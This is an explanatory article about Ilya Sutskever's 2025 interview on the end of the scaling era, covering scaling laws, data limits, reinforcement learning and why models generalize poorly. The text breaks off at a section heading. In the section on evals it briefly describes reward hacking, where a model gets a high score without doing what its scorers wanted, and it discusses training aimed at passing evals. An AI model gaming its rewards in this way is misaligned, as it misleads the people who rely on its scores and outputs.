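# Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview on the end of the scaling era and why AI models generalize worse than people

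## Who is Ilya Sutskever, and what was this interview?

On 25 November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), a 96-minute interview with the computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and now runs a much smaller company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling", in which companies improved their models mainly by using more data, larger networks and more compute (the calculation needed to train or run a model), and that the field was now returning to an "age of research". He said that today's models generalize far worse than people do, meaning that they are much worse at applying what they learn to new situations. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

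Those three claims made the interview newsworthy. Patel put investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, and much of that money was invested in the expectation that more compute would keep producing better models. The Decoder (2025) reported the next day that Sutskever saw AI development at a turning point. It later added his clarification that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but "something important" would still be missing.

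### From AlexNet to OpenAI

Sutskever was born in 1986 in Gorky, Soviet Union, grew up in Jerusalem and moved to Canada at 16. He earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training it means adjusting the strengths of the connections, known as weights or parameters. In 2012 Sutskever, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin and led most of the field to adopt neural networks.

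Sutskever left Google at the end of 2015, after a few years there, to help found OpenAI, where he became chief scientist. He co-authored the paper on GPT-3, the 2020 language model whose results led much of the industry to scale up, and he did as much as anyone to commit OpenAI to scaling. He also led early research behind o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. In the 2025 interview, he was therefore largely criticizing methods he had helped build. His knowledge of current practice was less direct, because he had left OpenAI 18 months earlier. When he told Patel that companies now used more compute for reinforcement learning than for the earlier stage of training, he cited what people say on Twitter.

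His departure followed a failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever sat on the board that voted Altman out in November 2023. In May 2026 he testified about the removal in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", which he presented to the board in a 52-page document. Within days of the vote, he signed a letter supporting Altman's return. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his explanation that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman testified a day after Sutskever and rejected the portrayal of him as dishonest.

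Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 but kept his shares. He said in court that they were worth about $5 billion in November 2025, the month of the interview. He therefore had a financial interest in both sides of his argument, because he owned part of a company built on scaling and also had a start-up whose appeal to investors depends on there being a better approach than scaling.

### Safe Superintelligence before the interview

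Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with co-founders Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Fortune, 2024). Their founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, announced a "straight-shot" laboratory whose only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The founders argued that the laboratory would face no commercial pressure because it would release no lesser products along the way.

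In September 2024 SSI raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion from NFDG (the investment firm of Gross and his partner Nat Friedman), Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel. By February 2025 it was negotiating for more than $1 billion at a valuation of over $30 billion, with the San Francisco firm Greenoaks planning to invest $500 million, Fortune (2025) reported. The round raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to *AI Innovator Safe Superintelligence Raises $2B at $32B Valuation* (Bowden, 2025). SSI's valuation had grown more than sixfold in about seven months although it had no product or revenue, which suggests that investors were mostly paying for Sutskever's record.

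Meta, the owner of Facebook, then tried to buy SSI, which declined. Globes' *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer* relays reports that Meta also failed to hire Sutskever before pursuing Gross, then SSI's chief executive. Gross left on 29 June 2025. In a message to staff and investors, which Safe Superintelligence (2025) published on 3 July, Sutskever wrote that Gross's time at the company had "been winding down", and that he himself was taking over as chief executive, with Levy as president. He mentioned rumours that companies wanted to acquire SSI, but did not connect them with Gross.

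Sutskever was blunter when Patel asked why a co-founder would leave a company that was making breakthroughs. He replied that SSI was raising money at $32 billion when Meta offered to buy it, that he said no, and that "my former cofounder in some sense said yes." He added that Gross gained a lot of near-term liquidity (cash in place of shares that are hard to sell) and was the only person from SSI to join Meta. In parting words quoted by Calcalist, Gross spoke warmly of the team he was leaving. Sutskever's account gives a plausible motive for the departure, but it does little to settle whether SSI was making breakthroughs. The company had shown no product or demonstration, and he said only that it had made "quite good progress" over the past year.

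### How companies make a language model

Most of the technical argument in the interview concerns the stages of making a language model, and one small example can illustrate them all. Suppose a programmer writes a function that averages a list of numbers. It crashes when the list is empty because it divides by zero.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. Engineers cut a vast body of text, including web pages, books and public code, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token the probability *p*, its error, or loss, is −ln *p*: about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to the loss and shifts all of them slightly to reduce it, over trillions of tokens. The text contains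 many averaging functions, some with a line that guards against an empty list, and forum posts explaining the crash that an empty list can cause. A network that predicts such text well has to pick up something about how code behaves. Sutskever considers the main strengths of pretraining to be the amount of data and the fact that nobody has to think hard about which data to include.

A pretrained model continues text. Given the faulty function, it may write a fix or another function with the same fault, because its training data contain many examples of both.

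Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the model more likely to produce the repair. Engineers now have the model try to fix the function many times, and each attempt can take thousands of steps of reasoning and editing. A test program runs every finished attempt on an ordinary list and on an empty one, and scores it 1 if both work and 0 if either fails. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Sutskever pointed out a drawback of this simple form of RL: the model learns nothing until it has finished an attempt, and then every step in it gets the same score. Where no automatic test exists, as with the tone of a reply, people can rate sample answers, and engineers use the ratings to train a second model to do the scoring.

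Evals, also called benchmarks, are standard tests of what a model can do. One eval might consist of 500 bugs from real software projects, ideally none of them in the training data, and the score is the percentage the model fixes. Companies publish these scores when they release a model.

When a company deploys a model, it usually freezes the weights. Suppose our programmer pastes in her function and mentions that at her firm an empty list should return "no data". The model can use that remark for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change. She will have to repeat the remark tomorrow unless the software around the model has saved a note and supplies it again. A new colleague would have learned the rule. Models deployed this way lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after release.

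Generalization is how well what a learner picks up in training carries over to new situations. The standard textbook measure compares a model's error on its training examples with its error on new examples from the same source. A model that repairs an averaging function it has never seen passes this kind of test. Sutskever meant something broader, such as whether practice on thousands of small, automatically scored bugs also makes the model better at noticing that a repair will disrupt a monthly report that depends on the function. A good human programmer usually learns to notice this after far less practice.

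### "New ideas are overrated"

Sutskever had been on the podcast before, in 2023, when he was still OpenAI's chief scientist. One chapter of that conversation is titled "New ideas are overrated", which seems at odds with a later interview about the return of research, but the phrase is Patel's, not Sutskever's. Patel had asked how he divided his working time between getting training runs to work and coming up with new ideas. Sutskever said that new ideas were important but a modest part of the work, and that understanding results mattered more. He described having an idea as wondering what would happen if one tried something, and understanding as finding out what is really going on inside a system and why people build it one way and not another. When Patel asked which of the two had produced his 2012 result on images, Sutskever called it "a new understanding of very old things."

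Later in the same interview he gave a larger example. Neural networks and backpropagation were both old, but he considered it a giant conceptual breakthrough to realize that a big network trained with backpropagation could do a great deal. What he meant by "understanding" in 2023 is therefore close to what he called "research" in 2025, and the chapter title makes the reversal look bigger than it was.

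But his outlook changed. In 2023 he said that hardware wasn't an obstacle to anything he wanted to try, that the data supply was still quite good but would eventually run out, and that the existing approach would go "really, really far", though it was probably not quite the final form of AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do). In 2025 he expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and he complained that there were more companies than ideas. He also changed his mind about what counts as AGI. In 2023 he gave the average college undergraduate as an example, but in 2025 he said that a human being is not an AGI, because people know rather little and depend on continual learning.

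In 2023, Patel asked Sutskever to suppose that AI had produced little economic value by 2030 and to explain why. Sutskever thought this unlikely, but in an answer that now looks like a forecast, he said the reason would be that AI was too unreliable and people still had to check every answer.

### The course of the conversation

The 2025 interview begins close to that point, with models that do very well on hard evals but, when a user asks them to fix a bug, reintroduce one they had just removed. About ten minutes in, the talk turns to whether emotions help people judge how a decision is going. Scaling comes up at 19 minutes and generalization at 25. When Patel asks how to make models learn as people do, Sutskever says he has opinions but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them in detail, so outsiders can test only his diagnosis of the problem.

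From 36 minutes, the two discuss SSI's plan to go straight for superintelligence and the idea of a system that learns its jobs after release. The longest chapter starts at 55 minutes and lasts 23 minutes. It covers alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match what its makers or humanity would want. The exchange about Gross and Meta comes next, followed by the forecast of 5 to 20 years.

Near the end of the interview, Patel asks about self-play, in which copies of a model train by competing with one another. It had attracted Sutskever because it needs compute but no data. He now thinks the older form of self-play builds only a narrow set of skills, such as negotiation and strategy, though he sees a similar idea in setups where one model is rewarded for finding mistakes in another's work.

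The last question is about research taste. Sutskever says he looks for beauty, simplicity and the right sort of inspiration from the brain. He thinks the artificial neuron was worth borrowing because the brain has so many neurons, whereas the brain's folds probably don't matter. Researchers use such considerations to form what he calls a "top-down belief" about how things have to be. They need one because a failed experiment can mean either that the idea is wrong or that the code has a bug, and they may not be able to tell which from the data alone.

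## Did he say that scaling had stopped working, and has it?

Sutskever did not say in the interview that scaling had stopped working. He said that companies could no longer rely on it as a plan, because the recipe they had been scaling depends on a limited supply of data, and because he doubted that even a hundred times more of everything would transform what AI can do. Many people thought he meant something stronger, and three days later he posted a clarification on X. Research on scaling and the performance of models in 2026 fit the clarification well, but they provide much less evidence about whether his doubt was right.

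### The argument in the interview

In Sutskever's account, AI went through an age of research from 2012 to 2020. People tried different ideas and looked for interesting results, and they didn't need much hardware to do it. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, the chips on which most neural networks run. The inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 GPUs in any experiment. He estimated that those 64 GPUs, from 2017, would equal about two of today's.

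The field then learned from GPT-3 and from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as the model grows, that increasing compute, data and network size together reliably produces a better model. Sutskever dated this age of scaling to approximately 2020 to 2025.

Sutskever thinks everyone adopted the same recipe partly because it was a safer investment than research. A company that funds research asks its researchers to come up with something, and they may come back with nothing. A company that bought more data and compute for pretraining knew it would get something for its money, and Sutskever called this "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". He also thinks the word "scaling" had an influence, because people took it as an instruction.

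Pretraining needs data, and the data is finite. When it runs out, Sutskever said, a company can try a "souped-up" pretraining with a different recipe, turn to reinforcement learning (RL), or find something else. Many companies had already turned to RL, which can use a lot of compute because each attempt at a task is long and the model learns relatively little from it. He was reluctant to call this scaling, and would rather ask whether it was the most productive use of a company's compute.

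In the last step of his argument, Sutskever said that 100 times more scale would make a difference "for sure", but that he didn't think it would transform everything. He offered no measurement to support this judgement, and nobody could have given him one without building the larger system. His conclusion that the field is back in the age of research, "just with big computers", therefore rests partly on a claim about data that others can check and partly on the intuition of someone with an unusually good record in such matters.

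Patel objected that researchers kept using more compute after AlexNet, and that the transformer became standard only because people tested it at larger and larger sizes. Sutskever agreed. The two ages are therefore less distinct than their names suggest, and his point is clearer as a claim about whether computing power or ideas were scarce. He said that in the 1990s some people had good ideas but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly, whereas by 2025 computers were big enough to test most ideas and there were too few ideas. He accepted that when every company uses the same method, the one with more compute has a big advantage.

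### The post of 28 November

Sutskever wrote on X that one of his points had not come across. He said that scaling current methods would keep leading to improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. The Decoder reported this as Sutskever walking back his comments about the end of scaling.

The transcript mostly contradicts that reading. About 66 minutes in, Sutskever predicts that what people are doing now will "go some distance and then peter out". In his next sentence, he says it "will continue to improve" but will not be "it", meaning a system that generalizes reliably. He therefore makes both of the post's points in the interview, where he also concedes that 100 times more scale would make a difference.

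Sutskever's post restated what he had said in the interview, except that he now said scaling would not stall. In the interview he had used the phrase "peter out", which normally means dwindling to nothing and is hard to reconcile with continued improvement. When Patel later asked what it would look like if the current approach "stalls out", Sutskever took up the phrase without objecting. He said the companies would all look very similar and could still make "a stupendous revenue", though perhaps not profits. He had either been careless with his wording in the interview or been describing something other than technical progress, such as companies' failure to pull ahead of one another.

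### What he had said in 2024

A year earlier he had sounded more categorical. Hu and Tong (2024) wrote in the Reuters report *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* that Sutskever had told them results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "Plateaued" is the reporters' paraphrase. They quote him directly as saying that the 2010s were the age of scaling, that the field is now back in "the age of wonder and discovery", and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

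These dates don't match the ones he gave Patel. The decade he called the age of scaling in 2024 made up most of the age of research in his 2025 account. The later version fits the history of language models better, because GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and the race to build bigger models followed it. But the discrepancy is a reason not to treat the two ages as precisely defined periods. Both times, he thought companies were scaling the wrong thing, or at least hadn't thought enough about what to scale. He had made the same complaint when Safe Superintelligence raised its first large sum in September 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new AI age of discovery* quotes him as saying that everyone talks about the scaling hypothesis and "neglects to ask, what are we scaling?"

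In December 2024 he made the data argument in a talk at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, as transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He said that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters of chips, but data doesn't, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached peak data. According to a news report reposted by Low (2024), he also said that existing data could still take AI further. His argument therefore already included the qualification that people missed in November 2025.

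In the talk, Sutskever hinted at what he hoped would come next. According to McKay's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, he compared scaling in AI with scaling in evolutionary biology. He showed a chart of brain mass against body mass in mammals. Most species fall along one line, but the ancestors and close relatives of modern humans follow a steeper one. He reasoned that since evolution had found a different way to scale brains, AI researchers might find a different way to scale models. A steeper line has an exact counterpart in the mathematics of pretraining.

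### What a scaling law predicts

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws that favoured very large networks. Two years later a team at Google's DeepMind laboratory corrected them. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. People usually call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built with it:

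L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss (−ln *p* for the token that actually came next), averaged over a text.
- N is the number of parameters in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The team estimated it at 1.69.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a network of limited size. A is 406.4 and α is 0.34.
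- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text, and seeing it only once. B is 410.7 and β is 0.28.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those numbers, the network term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so a company with 100 times the compute could train a network ten times larger on ten times as much text. The table shows this case and another in which the company has the same compute but can't find any more text.

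| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Network term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 100 times the compute, more text | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 100 times the compute, same text | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.017 | 0.163 | 1.87 |

With more text, the part of the loss that training can remove falls from about 0.25 to 0.12, so a hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves it. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again, but that would remove only 0.06. Even if the law holds perfectly, each step takes 100 times as much compute as the one before and brings half the improvement. A new model can therefore disappoint while the scaling law still holds, which helps to explain why reports in 2024 described a plateau while the heads of the leading companies denied one. *Is deep learning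 actually hitting a wall?* cites a report that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as seeing no evidence "that things are leveling off", though he added that progress could stop at any time. Sam Altman replied, "There is no wall."

The last row of the table illustrates Sutskever's argument about data with numbers. If the training text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss falls only to 1.87, and no network, however large, could get it below about 1.85. Nearly half of the benefit of the extra compute depends on having more training text.

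Multiplying N and D by the same factor is a mild simplification. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute only to the extent that α and β differ, and they are close. With the published values, the best way to use 100 times more compute would be to make the network about 8 times larger and train it on 12 to 13 times more text, and the predicted loss would still be 1.81.

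The extrapolation is less secure. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that when the Chinchilla formula was fitted to small training runs and used to predict runs with up to 50 times more compute, its predictions got worse as the gap widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves noticed that their best results curved slightly away from a straight line as models grew. The figure of 1.81 illustrates how the formula works and isn't a measurement of any real model.

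The Chinchilla work also doesn't fit neatly into the two ages, because it was research that succeeded in the middle of the age of scaling. Under the formulas of 2020, the best model to train with 10^21 calculations had 4.68 billion parameters. The DeepMind team thought a model with 2.86 billion, trained on more text, would be better. They trained one model close to each size with the same amount of computation, and the smaller one performed better. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier formulas were wrong because they relied on measurements from early in training, before the models had settled. GPT-3 was trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. In Sutskever's phrase, companies had been scaling the wrong thing, and a better experiment corrected the mistake.

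Scaling laws also show what a new recipe would have to achieve. With β at 0.28, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. Theory cited by Hoffmann and colleagues would allow an exponent of up to 0.5, which would lower that to four times as much. They wrote that future training methods should try to raise both exponents. Doing so would produce the steeper line on Sutskever's chart, and a model would learn more from each page.

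### From prediction error to ability

A drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the typical probability the model gives to the right next token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. A perfect predictor would reach only 18.5%. But people buy models for what they can do, and these numbers are little help in predicting whether the larger model can run a laboratory or repair a program. People on both sides of the argument about scaling can cite them as support.

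Those who expect much from scale can point out that small improvements compound over a long task. A model that has to get 100 steps right in a row will complete the task in 37% of attempts if it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and in 61% if it succeeds 99.5% of the time. A change that would barely show in an average can make the difference between a model that needs constant checking and one that a company can use. In addition, most tokens are easy to predict from grammar or the last few words, so further improvement is likely to come on the hard ones, where knowledge and reasoning matter.

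A sceptic can answer that the average loss doesn't show where the improvement comes from. A model can reduce its loss by memorizing more surnames, song lyrics and boilerplate from company websites, without getting better at noticing its own mistakes. Researchers also measure the loss on text from the same kinds of source as the training data, so it can keep falling while the model still generalizes poorly in Sutskever's broader sense. Published scaling laws are consistent with both his doubt about a hundredfold increase and the opposite view.

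### How much data is left?

The best-known estimate of the data limit comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. After adjusting for quality and repetition, they put the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a likely range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected companies to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

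Hoffmann and colleagues' calculations for larger models show how near that limit is. By one of their methods, a network of a trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens. With 110 times as much compute, the best choice would be a network of ten trillion parameters trained on 292 trillion tokens. For a company already training at the first of these sizes, the hundredfold increase that Sutskever asked about would therefore take nearly all the text that Epoch AI thinks exists. The parametric formula given above results in an even higher requirement of more than 1,400 trillion tokens. The gap between these two results from the same paper is a fair indication of how uncertain such projections are.

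Good text became scarce well before text in general. Chinchilla's training data in 2022 included each Wikipedia article 3.4 times on average, while the team used only an eighth of their stock of public code. Companies also often use more data than the formula recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will run a model for millions of customers has good reason to train a smaller one, which is cheaper to run, and to compensate for its size with far more training text.

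Sutskever's premise is therefore sound for human writing but weaker for data in general. gdymind, who took notes at a question-and-answer session with Google's Gemini team at NeurIPS in 2025, records that a team member didn't quite believe pretraining data was running out, because Gemini trained on only a portion of the available video. These are one listener's notes of a remark by someone with a reason to be optimistic, but the point about video is plausible. Still, a model may not learn as much from a trillion tokens of video as from a trillion tokens of books. According to the same notes, the team also spends a lot of effort on filtering, because text generated by weaker models increasingly fills parts of the web and can harm the models that train on it.

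### What Google said about Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 a week before the interview came out, and it looked like a direct counterexample. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, wrote on X that, contrary to the popular belief that scaling was over, the team had improved both pretraining and the training that follows it. He said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, and that he saw no sign of a limit. Sutskever told Patel that, going by what some people said on Twitter, Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining.

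But Google may have gotten more out of pretraining either by doing more of it, with a larger network and more data, or by doing it better. A month later Sebastian Borgeaud, a pretraining lead for Gemini 3 who had also worked on Chinchilla, gave an interview that suggests doing it better mattered at least as much. Turck's (2025) summary, in *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead*, describes a move from an era of "infinite data" to one in which data is limited, and in which choosing the data and measuring its effect matter as much as having a lot of it. In this account scaling laws still hold, but scale isn't all that matters. Borgeaud nevertheless saw no end to progress.

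That is close to what Sutskever had called souped-up pretraining. The two men have different expectations, but they largely agree that the old recipe of adding more text had become harder to follow, and that a team that changed the recipe got a large improvement. Google has not published Gemini 3's size or the compute used to train it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from method. Gemini 3 is evidence against the claim that pretraining had plateaued, if Sutskever ever put it that way, but not against the claim that further progress would need research.

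### Does reinforcement learning scale?

Patel complained in the interview that RL had nothing like the clean laws of pretraining. Researchers had in fact begun to look for one. A month earlier, Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), had proposed an S-shaped curve for the share of problems that a model solves after a given amount of RL:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

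Here C is the compute spent on RL, and R(C) is the resulting pass rate. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the upper limit that the pass rate approaches as training continues (unrelated to the A in the Chinchilla formula). C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In an invented example, a model starts at 40% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1 and C_mid equal to 10,000 hours of GPU time. After 10,000 hours it solves 50% of the problems. A tenfold increase to 100,000 hours raises that to 58%, and another tenfold increase to a million hours raises it to just under 60%.

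Pretraining also approaches a limit, but that limit is set by the unpredictability of language. In RL, the ceiling depends on the model, the problems and the training method, and it can be far below a perfect score. Khatri and colleagues found that some training recipes level off at higher performance than others, while many technical choices only change how fast a model reaches its ceiling. A company whose model is near its ceiling can gain more from a better recipe than from ten times the compute, which is roughly what Sutskever advises.

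It is hard to say whether the large companies are near such a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the curve usually flattens only late in training, well beyond what most researchers can afford. Several teams in 2026 instead used a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both laws fit existing measurements almost perfectly. In the invented example, someone who drew a straight line through the results at 10,000 and 100,000 hours would predict 66% at a million hours, six points above the ceiling. Sutskever asked about a 100-fold increase in compute, while the paper found that predictions were highly reliable up to about a twofold increase in mathematics and more erratic in coding and planning.

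Finding out is also becoming more expensive. When RL used 1% of a training run's compute, doing ten times as much raised the total by only 9%. If RL already takes as much compute as pretraining, as Sutskever had heard, doing ten times as much makes the whole run five or six times as expensive. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* makes this argument, drawing on an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, and concludes that further gains from RL will soon cost too much. It is too pessimistic if training becomes more efficient or if companies are willing to pay, and they have kept raising their spending. But it is right that some of the quick progress of 2024 and 2025 came from starting with very little RL, which can't be repeated.

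Patel has a different objection to scaling RL. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he describes an industry that builds practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that if AI will soon be able to learn on the job, there is little point in training all these skills into it beforehand. He takes the effort companies put into this training as a sign that they don't expect such AI soon. This is weak evidence of what they believe, since they may want a useful product in the meantime. But his examples do show that somebody has to decide what a model practises with RL, whereas pretraining improved it at nearly everything at once.

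### New methods that use more compute

The biggest change between Sutskever's remarks to Reuters and his interview with Patel was the rise of reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the first to become widely known. Hu and Tong quote Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, as saying that in an earlier poker project, letting a program think for 20 seconds about a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow game, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio for legal advice, but this is a rare case in which someone has expressed a new method's benefit as an equivalent increase in scale.

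*No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an article from the think tank CFG, cited the arrival of o1 to argue against reading too much into Sutskever's 2024 remarks. Pretraining is only one part of making a model, and progress in the other parts was fast. Longer reasoning also helps with training, because a model that thinks for longer finds more correct answers to learn from. The article concluded that compute might remain as central as it had been for the previous decade.

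This fits the history better than a simple alternation between research and scaling. Reasoning models came out of research, some of it Sutskever's own, and once they worked, they gave companies a new reason to buy chips, both for RL and for running the models. The transformer had done the same after 2017. If another idea like these appears, companies will presumably scale that too, and it will be hard to say whether it belongs to the age of research or the age of scaling. Sutskever partly acknowledged this when he told Patel that the line between scaling and just using one's resources becomes "a little bit ambiguous".

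### What models achieved in 2026

AI kept improving after the interview, so anyone who took it to mean that progress was about to stop was wrong. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the computer-checked proof shows that under a smooth outside force they can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dated from 1859.

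These results support Sutskever's 28 November post that current methods would not stall. They are harder to reconcile with the phrase "peter out". They also give some reason to question his doubt about scale, since AI has now visibly transformed one field, mathematics.

It is unclear how much of this was due to scale. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours come to about a century of continuous work, so OpenAI certainly used a lot of compute to search for the proof, but we can't tell from this whether the model was capable of it because of a bigger pretraining run, more RL or better methods for organizing many agents. Some of the ideas may also have come from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

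Mathematics also suits current methods unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, which gives RL an automatic score that is almost impossible to game, and a search by thousands of agents needs only one of them to succeed. Someone managing a hospital ward or a large piece of software has no such automatic check, and can't make 10,000 attempts and keep the best. Sutskever acknowledged in the interview that models were already better than the average person at mathematics and coding. He thought they were worse at learning, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show how much practice the model needed before it could find one.

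## Why do models that pass hard tests still fail at ordinary work?

In the first two minutes of the interview, Sutskever told Patel that models were doing very well on evals he considered hard, yet their economic impact seemed "dramatically behind". This unevenness, where a model does very hard things well but fails at easier ones, is usually called jaggedness. The word was still in use in November 2026, when Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

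Sutskever gave an example from vibe coding, in which a person asks for software in ordinary language and lets the model write it. The user reports a bug, and the model apologizes and fixes it but introduces a second one. When the user points that out, the model apologizes again and brings back the first.

A model could easily do this with the averaging function that crashes on an empty list. It might make the function return 0 for an empty list, which stops the crash but puts a false average of zero into the monthly report. When told about the false average, it might remove the line that returns 0, and the function would crash again. A junior programmer might make either mistake, but would be unlikely to repeat the cycle.

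### Two explanations

Sutskever offered two explanations but wasn't sure of either. The one he called "more whimsical" was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded and unaware. A model rewarded thousands of times in training for passing one check may address the reported problem but overlook what else the change affects.

The other explanation concerns how companies choose what to train on. Pretraining takes in nearly everything, but for RL people have to build environments, each with a kind of task and a way to score it. Sutskever had heard that every company had teams producing them. A team that wants good results on release day may ask which RL training would help with the evals. He thought teams did this inadvertently.

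Patel liked the idea and said that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers", which is harsher than what Sutskever had said. Reward hacking normally means that a model gets a high score without doing what the people scoring it wanted.

Training with the evals in mind explains the failures only if models also generalize weakly. Suppose a model succeeds at 50% of the problems in an eval and 50% of ordinary work tasks, and RL on eval-like problems then raises its eval score to 90%. If the whole gain carried over, its success rate at ordinary work would also rise to 90%, and the team's choice of training tasks would do no harm. If only a fifth of the gain carried over, that rate would rise to 58%, and the published eval score would overstate it by 32 points.

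Weak generalization wouldn't produce the gap between eval scores and ordinary work by itself either. If a team spread its training evenly over the work people want done, its model would score lower on evals but fail unexpectedly less often. Sutskever said that weak generalization combined with training aimed at evals could explain a lot of what people were seeing.

Patel saw two possible responses. A company can keep adding environments, so that a model practises good judgement about a codebase as well as winning coding competitions. Or researchers can find out why winning competitions doesn't improve the model's judgement, and look for a method that lets it learn from one environment and get better at others. Sutskever was interested in the second.

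### The two students

Sutskever illustrated the problem with two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes the techniques and reaches the top. The other thinks competitive programming is cool, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever asked which would do better later in their career, and Patel chose the second. Sutskever said models are like the first student "but even more", because companies collect every competition problem there is and then generate variations.

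The analogy does show that a test score is hard to interpret without knowing how much practice went into it. If two applicants were equally good, but one had needed only two weeks of practice and the other had needed longer, an employer would reasonably expect the first to learn the next skill faster. Companies publish their models' eval scores but rarely disclose how much training on similar problems it took to get them.

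The comparison between the two students doesn't establish that the practice did any harm. The first student may have been just as talented as the second, but more eager. Long practice makes a high score weaker evidence of talent, but it doesn't remove talent unless it crowds out something else, in which case the explanation is again single-mindedness.

The analogy also assumes the quality it is supposed to explain. Patel asked what the second student had done before the 100 hours, and Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one when he was an undergraduate. Patel suggested that pretraining might give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice without separate training, since much of what it needs is already somewhere in the data. Sutskever doubted that pretraining had any human counterpart.

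A further assumption is that employers need the second student. A person can't spend five years each on programming competitions, tax law and chip design, but a company can train a model in all three, pay for the training once and run as many copies as it likes. A model that resembles the first student in every subject will do most work if most of it consists of tasks that somebody can foresee and build an environment for, but not if the work depends on situations that nobody foresaw.

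### Does RL make models narrower?

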